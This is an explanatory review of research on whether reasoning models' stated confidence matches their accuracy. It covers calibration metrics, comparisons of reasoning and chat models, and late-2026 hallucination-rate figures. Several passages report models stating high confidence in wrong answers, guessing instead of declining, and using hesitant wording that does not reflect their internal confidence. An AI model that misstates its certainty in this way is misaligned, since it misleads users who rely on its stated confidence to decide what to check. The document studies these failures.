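# Overconfidence in large reasoning models, and whether their stated certainty tracks correctness under challenge

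## What does it mean for a model's confidence to match its accuracy?

A large reasoning model is overconfident when it attaches more confidence to its answers than its share of right answers justifies. A language model can produce a statement about its own reliability as easily as it produces an answer, and people use such statements to decide what to check. For example, a lawyer who reads "95% sure" may not check the answer. If only 60% of the answers the model labels "95% sure" are right, the lawyer would have been better off without the number.

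Psychologists documented the same failing in people in the 1970s, and machine-learning researchers borrowed much of their vocabulary. In a conversation, unlike a quiz, a user can dispute an answer, and the model can then defend, revise or abandon it. Testing whether the model's confidence holds up under such a challenge requires a way to read that confidence and a way to score it, and there are several of each.

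### What a reasoning model is

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in writing, in an extended chain of thought, before giving its final answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples. The training usually relies on reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts and the developer's software strengthens whatever led to high-scoring ones. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes reinforcement learning in its definition of a reasoning model.

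An ordinary chat model will also write out steps if the user asks for them. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, distinguish reasoning models by what they call slow thinking. The output of these models includes alternative approaches, checks and backtracking, and contains far more phrases such as "I think" and "maybe". The distinction is not sharp, since Alibaba's Qwen3 has a switch that turns its chain of thought on or off. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models may not reason at all on prompts they treat as easy, while GPT-6 Astra always reasons, according to *Reasoning*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software.

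How much of a model's reasoning a user can read depends on the company. OpenAI's models can generate anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning, according to its developer guide, *Reasoning models*, but the company releases only an optional summary. So for many widely used models, nobody outside the company can check the full reasoning for signs of doubt.

### Four ways to read confidence

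Stated confidence is the number or phrase a model gives when asked how likely its answer is to be right. Yoon and colleagues had models pick one of ten bins, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)", while Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked for a probability on every option of a multiple-choice question and rescaled the figures when they did not add up to 1. Measuring stated confidence requires no access to the model's internals, and the result refers to the claim rather than to its wording. But the model generates its stated confidence as text, like the rest of its output, and nothing in that process guarantees that it reflects anything about the answer.

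Token-probability confidence comes from the computation itself. Before writing each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. For a multiple-choice letter, the score is simply the probability of that letter. For an answer of $L$ tokens $t_1,\dots,t_L$ following a text $x$, researchers multiply the probabilities and often take the $L$-th root, so that long answers do not score low merely for being long:

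$$P_{\text{token}} = \left(\prod_{k=1}^{L} P(t_k \mid x, t_1,\dots,t_{k-1})\right)^{1/L}$$

Such a score measures uncertainty about words, not facts. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, pointed out that when a claim can be phrased in many ways, a model may give each phrasing a low probability even if the claim itself is in no doubt. A false sentence can also get a high probability because each word follows naturally from the ones before it. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows".

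Token probabilities are harder to interpret as confidence in reasoning models. By the time the model writes its final "C", the chain of thought has usually stated that the answer is C, so the probability of the letter is high even if the model expressed doubts earlier. Michael and colleagues ran into this problem in a preregistered comparison of token probabilities with stated confidence, which they still published, with a warning. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) describes a reasoning model's uncertainty as spread along the whole chain of thought, so that the last token reflects only a small part of it. In that study, a calibrated token score separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did in the non-reasoning models, but in the reasoning models stated confidence did better in four of seven comparisons.

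A hybrid is possible. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) takes the token probabilities of the confidence figure itself. The model is about to write the first decimal digit $d$ of its confidence, and the score averages over all ten digits, taking the midpoint of each interval:

$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10} + 0.05\right)$$

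If the model assigns 60% probability to "9" and 40% to "7", the result is 0.87. A reader of the text would most likely see only the 9.

P(True) is the probability a model gives to the statement that a particular answer is correct. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced the measure. The researchers had a model propose an answer, then showed it that answer, asked whether it was true or false, and recorded the probability of the word "True". This avoids the problem of paraphrase because the probability of one word represents confidence in the whole claim. However, they noticed that models tend to rate their own answers as plausible. Showing the model several of its other attempts at the same question before asking about one of them improved the result.

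Agreement between repeated samples requires no question about confidence at all. The researcher puts the same question $M$ times, collects answers $\hat{Y}_1,\dots,\hat{Y}_M$, and counts how many match the answer $\tilde{Y}$ under examination:

$$C_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{I}\{\hat{Y}_i = \tilde{Y}\}$$

Here $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the two match and 0 if they do not, so seven matches in ten give 0.7. Xiong and colleagues also varied the question between samples, by rewording it or adding a misleading hint ("I think the answer might be ..."), on the theory that a model is easier to mislead when it is unsure. The method multiplies the compute required, which is considerable when every sample includes a long chain of thought. It also cannot detect an error that the model makes every time.

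None of these measures of confidence has proved best, and they can give different results even for a single transcript. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared three of them on GPT-4.1 mini, a non-reasoning model, using 50 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). Stated confidence, however, worked best for deciding which answers to withhold. With so few questions, the margins of error were wide, and all the differences fell within them. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the model gave a readable confidence figure in only 3 of 50 cases, and the figures hardly varied.

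### What an ordinary user can see

A chat user can get a model's stated confidence by asking for it. They can also approximate sample agreement by asking the same question in several new conversations, though few people will. They can't see token probabilities or P(True).

Developers who pay for programmatic access can see less of a model's token probabilities than they used to. Mei and colleagues note that closed reasoning models generally do not reveal the underlying scores, and Michael and colleagues could get no usable token probabilities from OpenAI's o3 or from DeepSeek. According to the institute's documentation, OpenAI's interface rejects requests for log-probabilities from GPT-5.5 and later models while they reason, and from GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol under any setting. The evidence for Google's models is thinner. One developer's forum post, *Missing logprobs support in the newest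 Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, reports that neither model returns log-probabilities, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

Models with downloadable weights are the exception, because whoever runs the model can record every probability. Studies of token probabilities therefore mostly use open models, while research on the leading commercial models mostly examines their stated confidence.

### Scoring confidence against correctness

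Suppose a model answers $n$ questions. For question $i$, let $c_i$ be its confidence, between 0 and 1, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The confidence may come from any of the readings above.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every level $p$, the answers that carry confidence $p$ are right with frequency $p$:

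$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid c = p) = p$$

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every confidence level, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, however high or low that confidence is overall. A model can have either property without the other, and much of the confusion in this literature comes from studies that measure one and draw conclusions about both.

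The simplest measure is the overconfidence gap, mean confidence minus accuracy:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i$$

The gap is a model's average confidence minus its accuracy, so a positive gap means overconfidence and a negative one means underconfidence. Because the gap is a difference of averages, overconfidence on some questions can cancel underconfidence on others.

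Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents most of that cancelling. It sorts the answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the distance between mean confidence and accuracy inside each bin $B_m$, and averages those distances, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

A perfectly calibrated model has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. Because ECE uses the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy, it does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Researchers also group answers into bins in different ways. Ten bins of equal width are common, but Michael and colleagues added an eleventh for answers given with exactly 100% confidence, and Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of answers. ECE values from papers that use different bins are therefore not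 strictly comparable.

The Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since 1950, is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and confidence of 50% on everything scores 0.25. The squaring has a purpose. If an answer has a true chance $p$ of being right, the expected penalty for confidence $c$ is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

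which is smallest when $c = p$. Neither bluffing nor false modesty can improve the expected score. The right-hand side also shows why the Brier score registers both properties at once: one part is the squared calibration error, and the other shrinks only as confidence sorts answers into groups that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination alone. It is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. With $n_1$ right answers and $n_0$ wrong ones,

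$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\Bigl(\mathbb{I}\{c_i > c_j\} + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{I}\{c_i = c_j\}\Bigr)$$

A value of 1 means that every right answer outranks every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

### Two models with the same accuracy

Two imaginary models each get 8 of 10 questions right. Model A's stated confidence is always 95%. Model B's is 90% when it is right and 40% when it is wrong.

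| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Mean confidence | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Overconfidence gap | 0.15 | 0 |
| ECE | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.1825 | 0.04 |

All of A's answers fall into one bin, with confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.80, so its ECE is 0.15. B's answers fall into two bins. The eight answers it gave at 90% confidence were all correct, a gap of 0.1, and the two it gave at 40% were both wrong, a gap of 0.4. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the answers gives B an ECE of 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16.

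By ECE, B is very slightly worse than A. But a user of B can discard every answer marked 40% and keep eight correct ones, while a user of A can't tell which two to doubt. AUROC reflects this difference, because B gives the right answer higher confidence in all 16 pairings of a right answer with a wrong one, while A gives both the same confidence. The Brier score also reflects it, since A's 0.1825 consists of 0.0225 for miscalibration (0.15 squared) and 0.16 for not separating right answers from wrong ones.

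Simply replacing every 95% with 80% would repair A's calibration, bringing both the gap and the ECE to zero, but the AUROC would stay at 0.5. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) give the extreme case in a footnote to *Just Ask for Calibration*, where random guessing on yes-or-no questions with a constant 50% confidence has a perfect ECE. *CALIBER* (2026) gives the same reason for reporting ECE only alongside AUROC and the Brier score.

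In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the stated confidence of four models had an ECE between 0.16 and 0.27. A correction fitted on separate questions reduced that to between 0.005 and 0.032. The AUROC of the stated confidence was 0.53 to 0.60, not far above the 0.5 expected from chance, and a rescaling that preserves the order of the answers cannot raise it. Miscalibration is often easy to fix afterwards, but poor discrimination is not, because the stated confidence lacks the information needed to separate right answers from wrong ones.

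AUROC also has a limitation, because it can be high even when confidence doesn't depend on the answer given. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) simulated 100,000 questions with ten answers each and assigned confidence solely by the question's difficulty. ECE was perfect, the Brier score was 0.17 and AUROC was 0.83, all good results, even though a right and a wrong answer to the same question would get identical confidence. Kadavath and colleagues had a similar concern that their own models might have learned how hard a question is in general rather than whether they knew the answer. The distinction matters when a user challenges an answer, because the question stays the same and only the answer is in dispute.

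### How researchers began asking

In May 2022, Lin and colleagues were the first to show that a language model could express calibrated uncertainty about its own answers in words. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, each labelled with the model's measured accuracy on that type of problem, and then tested it on questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime below 208. GPT-3 was right far more often on the new questions (a median of 65%, against 21% in training), so confidence copied from training would have been much too low. Its stated confidence was somewhat too low, but still had a better (lower) Brier score than its token probabilities, 0.220 against 0.374. On multiplication and division, the token probabilities scored better, 0.104 against 0.155.

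Two months later Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, reported that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when they saw lettered options before choosing. Replacing one option with "none of the above" reduced accuracy and worsened calibration. The study measured confidence using the models' internal probabilities, and most of the models had not been trained as chat assistants.

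Developers tune chat assistants on human preferences, and there were signs that this distorts the models' internal probabilities. In 2023, Tian and colleagues instead asked assistants to state their confidence as a number, without training them to do so. For GPT-4 on trivia questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.024 for stated confidence and 0.078 for probabilities estimated from ten repeated samples. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions, stated confidence also had the lower ECE, 0.350 against 0.445, but both errors were too large for either method to be much use.

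A month later, Xiong and colleagues reported less encouraging results. Across five models and several kinds of task, stated confidence mostly fell between 80% and 100%, typically in multiples of five. On the school arithmetic problems they plotted, accuracy was well below stated confidence. Suitable prompts reduced the calibration error considerably, but it remained hard to tell right answers from wrong ones by the models' confidence.

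These early papers seem to contradict each other on whether stated confidence works better than the alternatives, and later papers have not settled the question. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) offers a partial explanation: which one works better can depend on how they are compared, even when the answers are identical.

### How high accuracy hides overconfidence

A model that nearly always states a confidence between 80% and 100% will look well calibrated on any task where it is right 80% to 100% of the time. Mei and colleagues point out that if stated confidence stays high regardless, expected calibration error (ECE) falls as accuracy rises, even if the model gets no better at judging its own answers. In their tests of four reasoning models on five benchmarks, higher accuracy went with lower ECE for every model.

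Confidence cannot exceed 100%, so the overconfidence gap can never be larger than the error rate. A model that is right 97% of the time can show a gap of at most 3 points, even if it is certain of every answer, while a model that is right 42% of the time can show a gap of up to 58 points.

The results of Michael and colleagues, who tested eleven models on six sets of questions, contain clear cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro stated 98% on average on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test and was right on 97% of them, for an ECE of 0.01. On true-or-false trivia it stated 99% and was right 85% of the time, and its ECE was 0.15. Its confidence had barely moved. Claude Sonnet 3.7 looked modest on school science questions, with 92% stated and 97% right. On the logic puzzles it stated 81% and was right 42% of the time. Accuracy had fallen by 55 points and confidence by 12. (The puzzle set was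 small, 86 questions after exclusions.)

Averaging across different kinds of questions can hide how the gap between confidence and accuracy varies. Across the whole study, mean confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, but this 9-point gap doesn't reflect the results for either the science questions or the puzzles.

Easy tests also leave few errors to examine. Claude Sonnet 3.7 got about 27 of 995 science questions wrong, so any estimate of how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones depends on those 27. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 95% confidence each time and gets 97 right. It is underconfident by 2 points on average, but the answers that could hurt somebody are the three it got wrong, and it was 95% sure of those too.

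## Are reasoning models overconfident in their first answers?

Reasoning models are usually overconfident in their first answers to hard questions. On questions they mostly get right, their stated confidence can closely match their accuracy or even fall below it. They are also better calibrated than comparable chat models in most tests, so some researchers can report that they express their confidence well while others report that they are overconfident. The main exception is obscure facts, on which small reasoning models were worse calibrated than their chat counterparts.

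### Reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts

The most favourable results come from Yoon and colleagues, who compared six open reasoning models with non-reasoning models built from the same base. For Qwen3, they compared a single model with its chain of thought switched on and off. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets, two of short factual questions and four of difficult multiple-choice questions, half of them mathematical. The researchers reported that the reasoning model had a lower ECE, a lower Brier score and a higher AUROC than its counterpart in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and question set.

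The factual questions are the more informative test because long reasoning adds little to accuracy there, so better calibration can't simply be a result of more right answers. On the trivia set TriviaQA, the chat model Qwen2.5-Instruct was right 72% of the time, and R1-Distill-Qwen, a reasoning model trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1, was right 73% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.129 for the chat model and 0.042 for the reasoning model. The chat model chose the 85% or 95% confidence bin for more than four in five questions. R1-Distill-Qwen used more of the scale, and above 60% its confidence closely matched its accuracy.

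On NonambigQA, the other factual set, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was right less often than its chat counterpart (57% against 64%) but was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.209 against 0.246. Writing out what a model recalls at length may improve its calibration even when the answer doesn't change. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) raises the question of whether a model has to explore possible answers in text before it can reliably summarize its confidence.

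The figure of 33 wins is uncertain because the paper's tables give two of the six reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, identical results to three decimal places on all six sets. At least one model's results are probably a copying mistake. The other four models won on all three measures in 20 of 24 settings. In three of the four exceptions, the chat model had the higher AUROC, which Yoon and colleagues traced to the multiple-choice format. A chat model tended to state 95% when the answer it had worked out was among the options, and 85% when it was not and the model had to pick the nearest one. These two values separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, although both were too high.

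A reasoning model that was better calibrated than its chat counterpart in this study could still be poorly calibrated. R1-Distill-Qwen rarely stated a confidence below 55%, but it was right only 49% of the time on NonambigQA. Its expected calibration error (ECE) on that dataset was 0.195, better than the chat model's 0.297 but still large.

### High confidence in wrong answers

Mei and colleagues tested four commercial reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. The models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. One model was asked what year the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a "splash piece" from the sculptor Richard Serra. It reasoned that Serra would have been in his early twenties and answered 1961 with a stated confidence of 75%, but the correct answer was 1969.

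Calibration was good on ARC-Challenge and MMLU, two older benchmarks, and much worse on StrategyQA, GPQA and SimpleQA. SimpleQA, which asks short questions about obscure facts, was among the hardest for these models. Claude was the best calibrated of the four and o3-mini the worst. Claude's calibration also depended least on how easy the questions were. Its correlation between accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) was −0.69, compared with −1 for Gemini. But each correlation is based on only five benchmarks, so the difference between the models may not mean much.

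This study had no matched chat models. Its only non-reasoning comparison is a published ECE for the original GPT-4. The paper prints this as 0.7 but describes it as lower than the ECE of all four reasoning models, so the number is almost certainly a misprint. The results therefore show how far these models' confidence was from their accuracy, but not whether reasoning training widened or narrowed that gap. They are compatible with those of Yoon and colleagues, because a model can be much better calibrated than its chat counterpart and still state 85% confidence on most of its mistakes.

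### LifeEval, a test that varies only the difficulty

SimpleQA and MMLU differ in much more than difficulty, so comparing benchmarks is a crude way to study its effect. Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test meant to vary difficulty and keep everything else the same. Each question gives the model a person's sex, their current age and a radius of 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The model guesses the person's age at death and states the probability that the guess is within that radius of the truth.

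Some versions are easy. If a man has already lived to 80, a guess that only has to be within 20 years is very likely to succeed. A guess that has to be within one year will probably fail when the model is given only the person's sex, and the model has enough information to recognize this.

The researchers took the true probabilities from the life tables of the US Social Security Administration. Let $q_i(s)$ be the chance that a person of sex $s$ who has reached age $i$ dies at that age. For someone who has reached age $a$, the chance of living to age $i$ is

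$$S_i(a,s) = \prod_{j=a}^{i-1}\bigl(1 - q_j(s)\bigr),$$

and the chance that a guess of $k$ years lands within radius $r$ is

$$p(k,r \mid a,s) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a,s)\, q_i(s).$$

Every answer has a known chance of being right, which the researchers can compare with the confidence the model stated. The ceiling for each question is the chance that the best possible guess is right, and Michael and colleagues define difficulty as 1 minus that ceiling. The ceiling averaged 56.8% over the whole test.

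They gave the test to five reasoning models and six chat models:

| | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean chance of being right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Mean stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of stated confidence with the true chance | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Increase in overconfidence with difficulty (slope) | 0.168 | 0.732 |

Reasoning and chat models guessed almost equally well, and both came close to the ceiling, but the reasoning models' confidence matched their accuracy more closely. Even the worst-calibrated reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 4, had a lower expected calibration error (0.063) than the best-calibrated chat model, GPT-4o (0.085).

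The slope in the last row shows how overconfidence changes as questions get harder. A slope of 0 would mean that confidence fell as fast as the chance of success, and a slope of 1 would mean that confidence did not fall at all. Claude Haiku 3, a small chat model, had a slope of 0.996, and its stated confidence averaged about 80%.

The reasoning and chat groups were not matched, and the chat group included small models such as Haiku and an 8-billion-parameter Llama. In the closest thing to a matched pair, DeepSeek's R1 was also better calibrated than V3, with an ECE of 0.031 against 0.124. A more serious concern is that the life tables may have been in the models' training data, and a reasoning model can work out a probability from remembered death rates. When a model recalls the date of an obscure event, it has no table to consult, and good calibration depends on some signal of whether the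 memory is right. LifeEval shows that reasoning models can adjust their stated confidence to difficulty when the difficulty is visible in the question, which is much easier than judging the reliability of a memory.

### The hard-easy effect

Averaged over all eleven models, stated confidence on LifeEval at the one-year radius was 34.2%, while the true chance of success was 9.6%. At the 20-year radius the models were underconfident, stating 80.5% when the true chance was 92.0%. Psychologists call overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones the hard-easy effect. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described it in people in 1977.

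Michael and colleagues favour regression to the mean, a statistical explanation that may account for both overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. Somebody who can only partly tell hard questions from easy ones will give the hard ones too much confidence and the easy ones too little.

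A simple model shows how this works. Suppose the chance of success on some type of question is $a$, and confidence $c$ follows it only part of the way from a fixed middle value $m$:

$$c = w a + (1-w)m, \qquad 0 < w < 1.$$

The overconfidence gap is then

$$c - a = (1-w)(m - a),$$

which is positive whenever the chance of success is below $m$ and negative whenever it is above. A straight line through the two LifeEval averages gives $w \approx 0.56$ and $m \approx 0.66$. On that rough reckoning, confidence fell by only 56 points for every 100-point fall in the chance of success, and the models were overconfident on anything they had less than about a 66% chance of getting right.

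Because of this effect, the overall 9-point gap that Michael and colleagues found depends on the mix of questions. The models were underconfident on school science and on reading comprehension (except for the smallest Llama), so more questions of those kinds would have shrunk or reversed the gap.

But regression to the mean can't fully explain the overconfidence, because it doesn't determine what the middle value is. A model whose confidence stayed around 40% would also show a hard-easy effect, but it would be underconfident on most tests. Michael and colleagues suggest that part of the overconfidence comes from "unknown unknowns", relevant facts that a model lacks with no sign that they are missing.

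### The same two models on different questions

Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, compared models at three stages of training. The first group were chat models with the usual training for assistants. The second had learned to imitate long chains of thought written by a stronger model, a method known as distillation. The third had also gone through reinforcement learning on problems such as mathematics or coding. Yoon and colleagues tested two of the same models on TriviaQA, the 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct and R1-Distill-Qwen, so the two studies can be set side by side. In this table, results for TriviaQA and NonambigQA come from Yoon and colleagues and the rest from Zeng and colleagues.

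| Questions | Accuracy, chat model | Accuracy, reasoning model | ECE, chat model | ECE, reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 72% | 73% | 0.129 | 0.042 |
| NonambigQA (facts) | 52% | 49% | 0.297 | 0.195 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 39% | 63% | 0.411 | 0.217 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 10% | 66% | 0.752 | 0.240 |
| FreshQA (recent facts) | 35% | 36% | 0.438 | 0.483 |
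| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 5% | 7% | 0.623 | 0.702 |

The reasoning model had lower ECE than the chat model on the first four sets and higher ECE on the last two. On the science and mathematics questions, much of the improvement came from higher accuracy. If all the calibration error on AIME was overconfidence, average stated confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, or about 85% for the chat model and 90% for the reasoning model. On that assumption, confidence rose by only about 5 points while accuracy rose by 56. The reasoning model's confidence also separated its right answers from its wrong ones better, with AUROC rising from 0.695 to 0.813.

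On SimpleQA, accuracy hardly changed, AUROC stayed at about 0.61, and ECE got worse. In Yoon and colleagues' tests, R1-Distill-Qwen rarely stated confidence below 55%, so it can't be calibrated on questions it gets right 7% of the time unless it starts stating much lower confidence.

The reasoning models also answered questions that the chat models declined. Across SimpleQA and FreshQA, Qwen2.5-Instruct declined 2,492 questions and R1-Distill-Qwen only 76. On the questions that only the reasoning model attempted, it was right 3.7% of the time with an ECE of 0.717, which implies an average stated confidence of roughly 75%. Zeng and colleagues suggest that small reasoning models may have become worse at recognizing the limits of their knowledge.

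This creates a problem for the comparison, because the researchers calculated ECE only on the factual questions a model attempted. The chat model's ECE therefore left out many of the questions it was most likely to get wrong. Zeng and colleagues checked for this by looking only at questions that both kinds of model had answered. Accuracy on these was practically the same, about 17%, but the reasoning model still had the higher ECE, 0.640 against 0.591, so selection doesn't account for the whole difference.

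Reinforcement learning reversed some of the loss of calibration. Skywork-OR1, made by training R1-Distill-Qwen further on mathematics, had an ECE of 0.624 on SimpleQA, level with the chat model, and also did better than R1-Distill-Qwen on science. Among the much larger DeepSeek models, R1 had a far lower ECE on SimpleQA than V3 (0.324 against 0.515) and was right more often (30% against 21%). Zeng and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison by SimpleQA's creators, in which OpenAI's o1 was better calibrated than GPT-4o and declined more questions. So reasoning training does not always make a model more overconfident about facts, and in these results it did so mainly in small models trained by imitation.

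### How researchers ask for the number

Some of the disagreement comes from the prompts. Yoon and colleagues had the models assess their own reasoning before choosing one of the ten labelled bins. Three of the reasoning models rarely made this assessment, so the researchers forced them to begin one by inserting a sentence into the chain of thought. Without that step, R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE on TriviaQA was 0.063 instead of 0.042.

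The confidence bins mattered more, because much of the reasoning models' advantage in calibration disappeared when Yoon and colleagues asked for a bare probability such as 0.95 instead. R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE on TriviaQA rose to 0.184, barely better than the chat model's 0.195, and on NonambigQA it was slightly worse, at 0.380 against 0.374. GLM-Z1 was clearly worse than its chat counterpart on NonambigQA, at 0.306 against 0.217. AUROC remained higher for the reasoning models in all these comparisons, for example 0.806 against the chat model's 0.735 for R1-Distill-Qwen on TriviaQA. The reasoning models were still better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones, but nearly all their confidence scores were too high.

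Mei, Michael, Zeng and their colleagues all asked for confidence as plain numbers, so the low ECEs on TriviaQA are partly a result of the labelled bins. The bins can't be the only reason, since reasoning models did very well on LifeEval with plain numbers.

Zeng and colleagues tried three prompts and concluded that the type of training mattered more than the wording. Most of their results support this, but SimpleQA provides an exception. When they asked for the confidence in a second message, after the answer, DeepSeek R1's ECE rose from 0.324 to 0.551, while V3's fell slightly, from 0.515 to 0.500. R1 was therefore better calibrated than V3 under the standard prompt but worse calibrated under this one, on the same questions. The standard prompt also included a sample reply with a confidence of 80%, and some models may have stayed close to that figure.

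### Hesitant wording and internal confidence

People who read a chain of thought may judge a model's certainty from its language as well as from a number at the end. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, studied whether that language matches confidence computed from the model's internals. They had another model score how decisive each step sounded, from 0 to 1, and compared the score $D$ with an internal confidence estimate $C$ for the same step:

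$$F = 1 - |D - C|$$

A value of 1 means the wording and the estimate agree perfectly. The score does not depend on whether the answer is correct, so a model can be perfectly faithful and still very overconfident if its wording and internal confidence are both too high.

To isolate the effect of reasoning training, the researchers compared two small chat models with versions trained on two million of R1's chains of thought. On the graduate-level questions of SuperGPQA, the decisiveness of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.804 to 0.463 after this training. One internal estimate, based on the model's hidden states and token probabilities, rose slightly, from 0.841 to 0.888. Faithfulness, averaged over the range of confidence the model used, dropped from 0.821 to 0.529. Qwen2.5 7B changed in the same direction. The trained models wrote "wait" and "maybe" much more often, but the internal estimates did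 not show a matching increase in doubt.

This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the findings of Yoon and colleagues. They compared stated confidence with correctness, while this study compared the tone of the reasoning with internal confidence. If a model's internal confidence is too high, more hesitant language could bring its tone closer to its accuracy while making that tone a less faithful reflection of its internal confidence.

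The models' tone also varied only weakly with difficulty. QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, was right on 87% of the competition mathematics problems and 11% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set written by experts to be very hard. Its decisiveness fell from 0.753 to 0.545. For an 8-billion-parameter version of R1, accuracy fell from 63% to 6% and decisiveness from 0.834 to 0.680. Decisiveness scores are not probabilities that an answer is right, so subtracting accuracy from them doesn't measure overconfidence. But the tone would give a reader little warning that an answer was likely to be wrong.

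How faithful a model appears also depends on how its internal confidence is estimated. Across whole chains of thought, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.631 with an estimate based on token probabilities, but only 0.104 with one based on repeated sampling. Gani and colleagues take this as a reason not to rely on any single estimate. The discrepancy also makes it hard to say what a model's internal confidence is.

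### How often the leading models guess in late 2026

The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes results for newer models on AA-Omniscience, a test of difficult factual questions that a model may decline to answer. The firm calculates a "hallucination rate" by dividing the number of wrong answers a model gave by the number of questions it did not answer correctly, including those it declined.

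In November 2026 the firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*). In late October it had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*). So when they don't know a fact, some of the strongest models guess at least half the time, while others rarely do.

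A strong model can have a high rate. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, Anthropic led the overall ranking mainly because its model guessed less, while OpenAI and xAI owed their places mainly to answering more questions correctly. The lowest rate in an Artificial Analysis listing from September 2026 was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a non-reasoning model with about a billion parameters. A model can get a rate that low by declining nearly every question it can't answer correctly.

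Guessing is also different from overconfidence. The test records whether a model answers, and the rate doesn't depend on any stated probability. A wrong answer of "1961, but I'm only 20% sure" counts the same as a wrong answer stated with certainty.

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right on every question, always states 60% confidence, and never declines to answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its hallucination rate is 100% because every question it fails to get right receives a wrong answer. Another model declines 95 questions out of 100, answers the other five with 99% confidence, and gets all five wrong. Its hallucination rate is 5%, and its overconfidence gap is 99 points.

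Whether a guess is sensible depends on what a wrong answer costs. The firm's overall index rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones and gives nothing for declining. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one, an answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1,$$

which is positive whenever $p$ is above 50%. A well-calibrated model aiming for the highest score would answer at 55% and be wrong on 45% of such questions. A user who would rather have no answer than a wrong one might want it to decline unless it was 90% sure. A 59% rate is therefore a good reason to check GPT-6.2 Astra's factual claims, but it can't tell a user whether an answer that the model calls 90% certain has a 90% chance of being right.

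## Does thinking longer make stated confidence more accurate?

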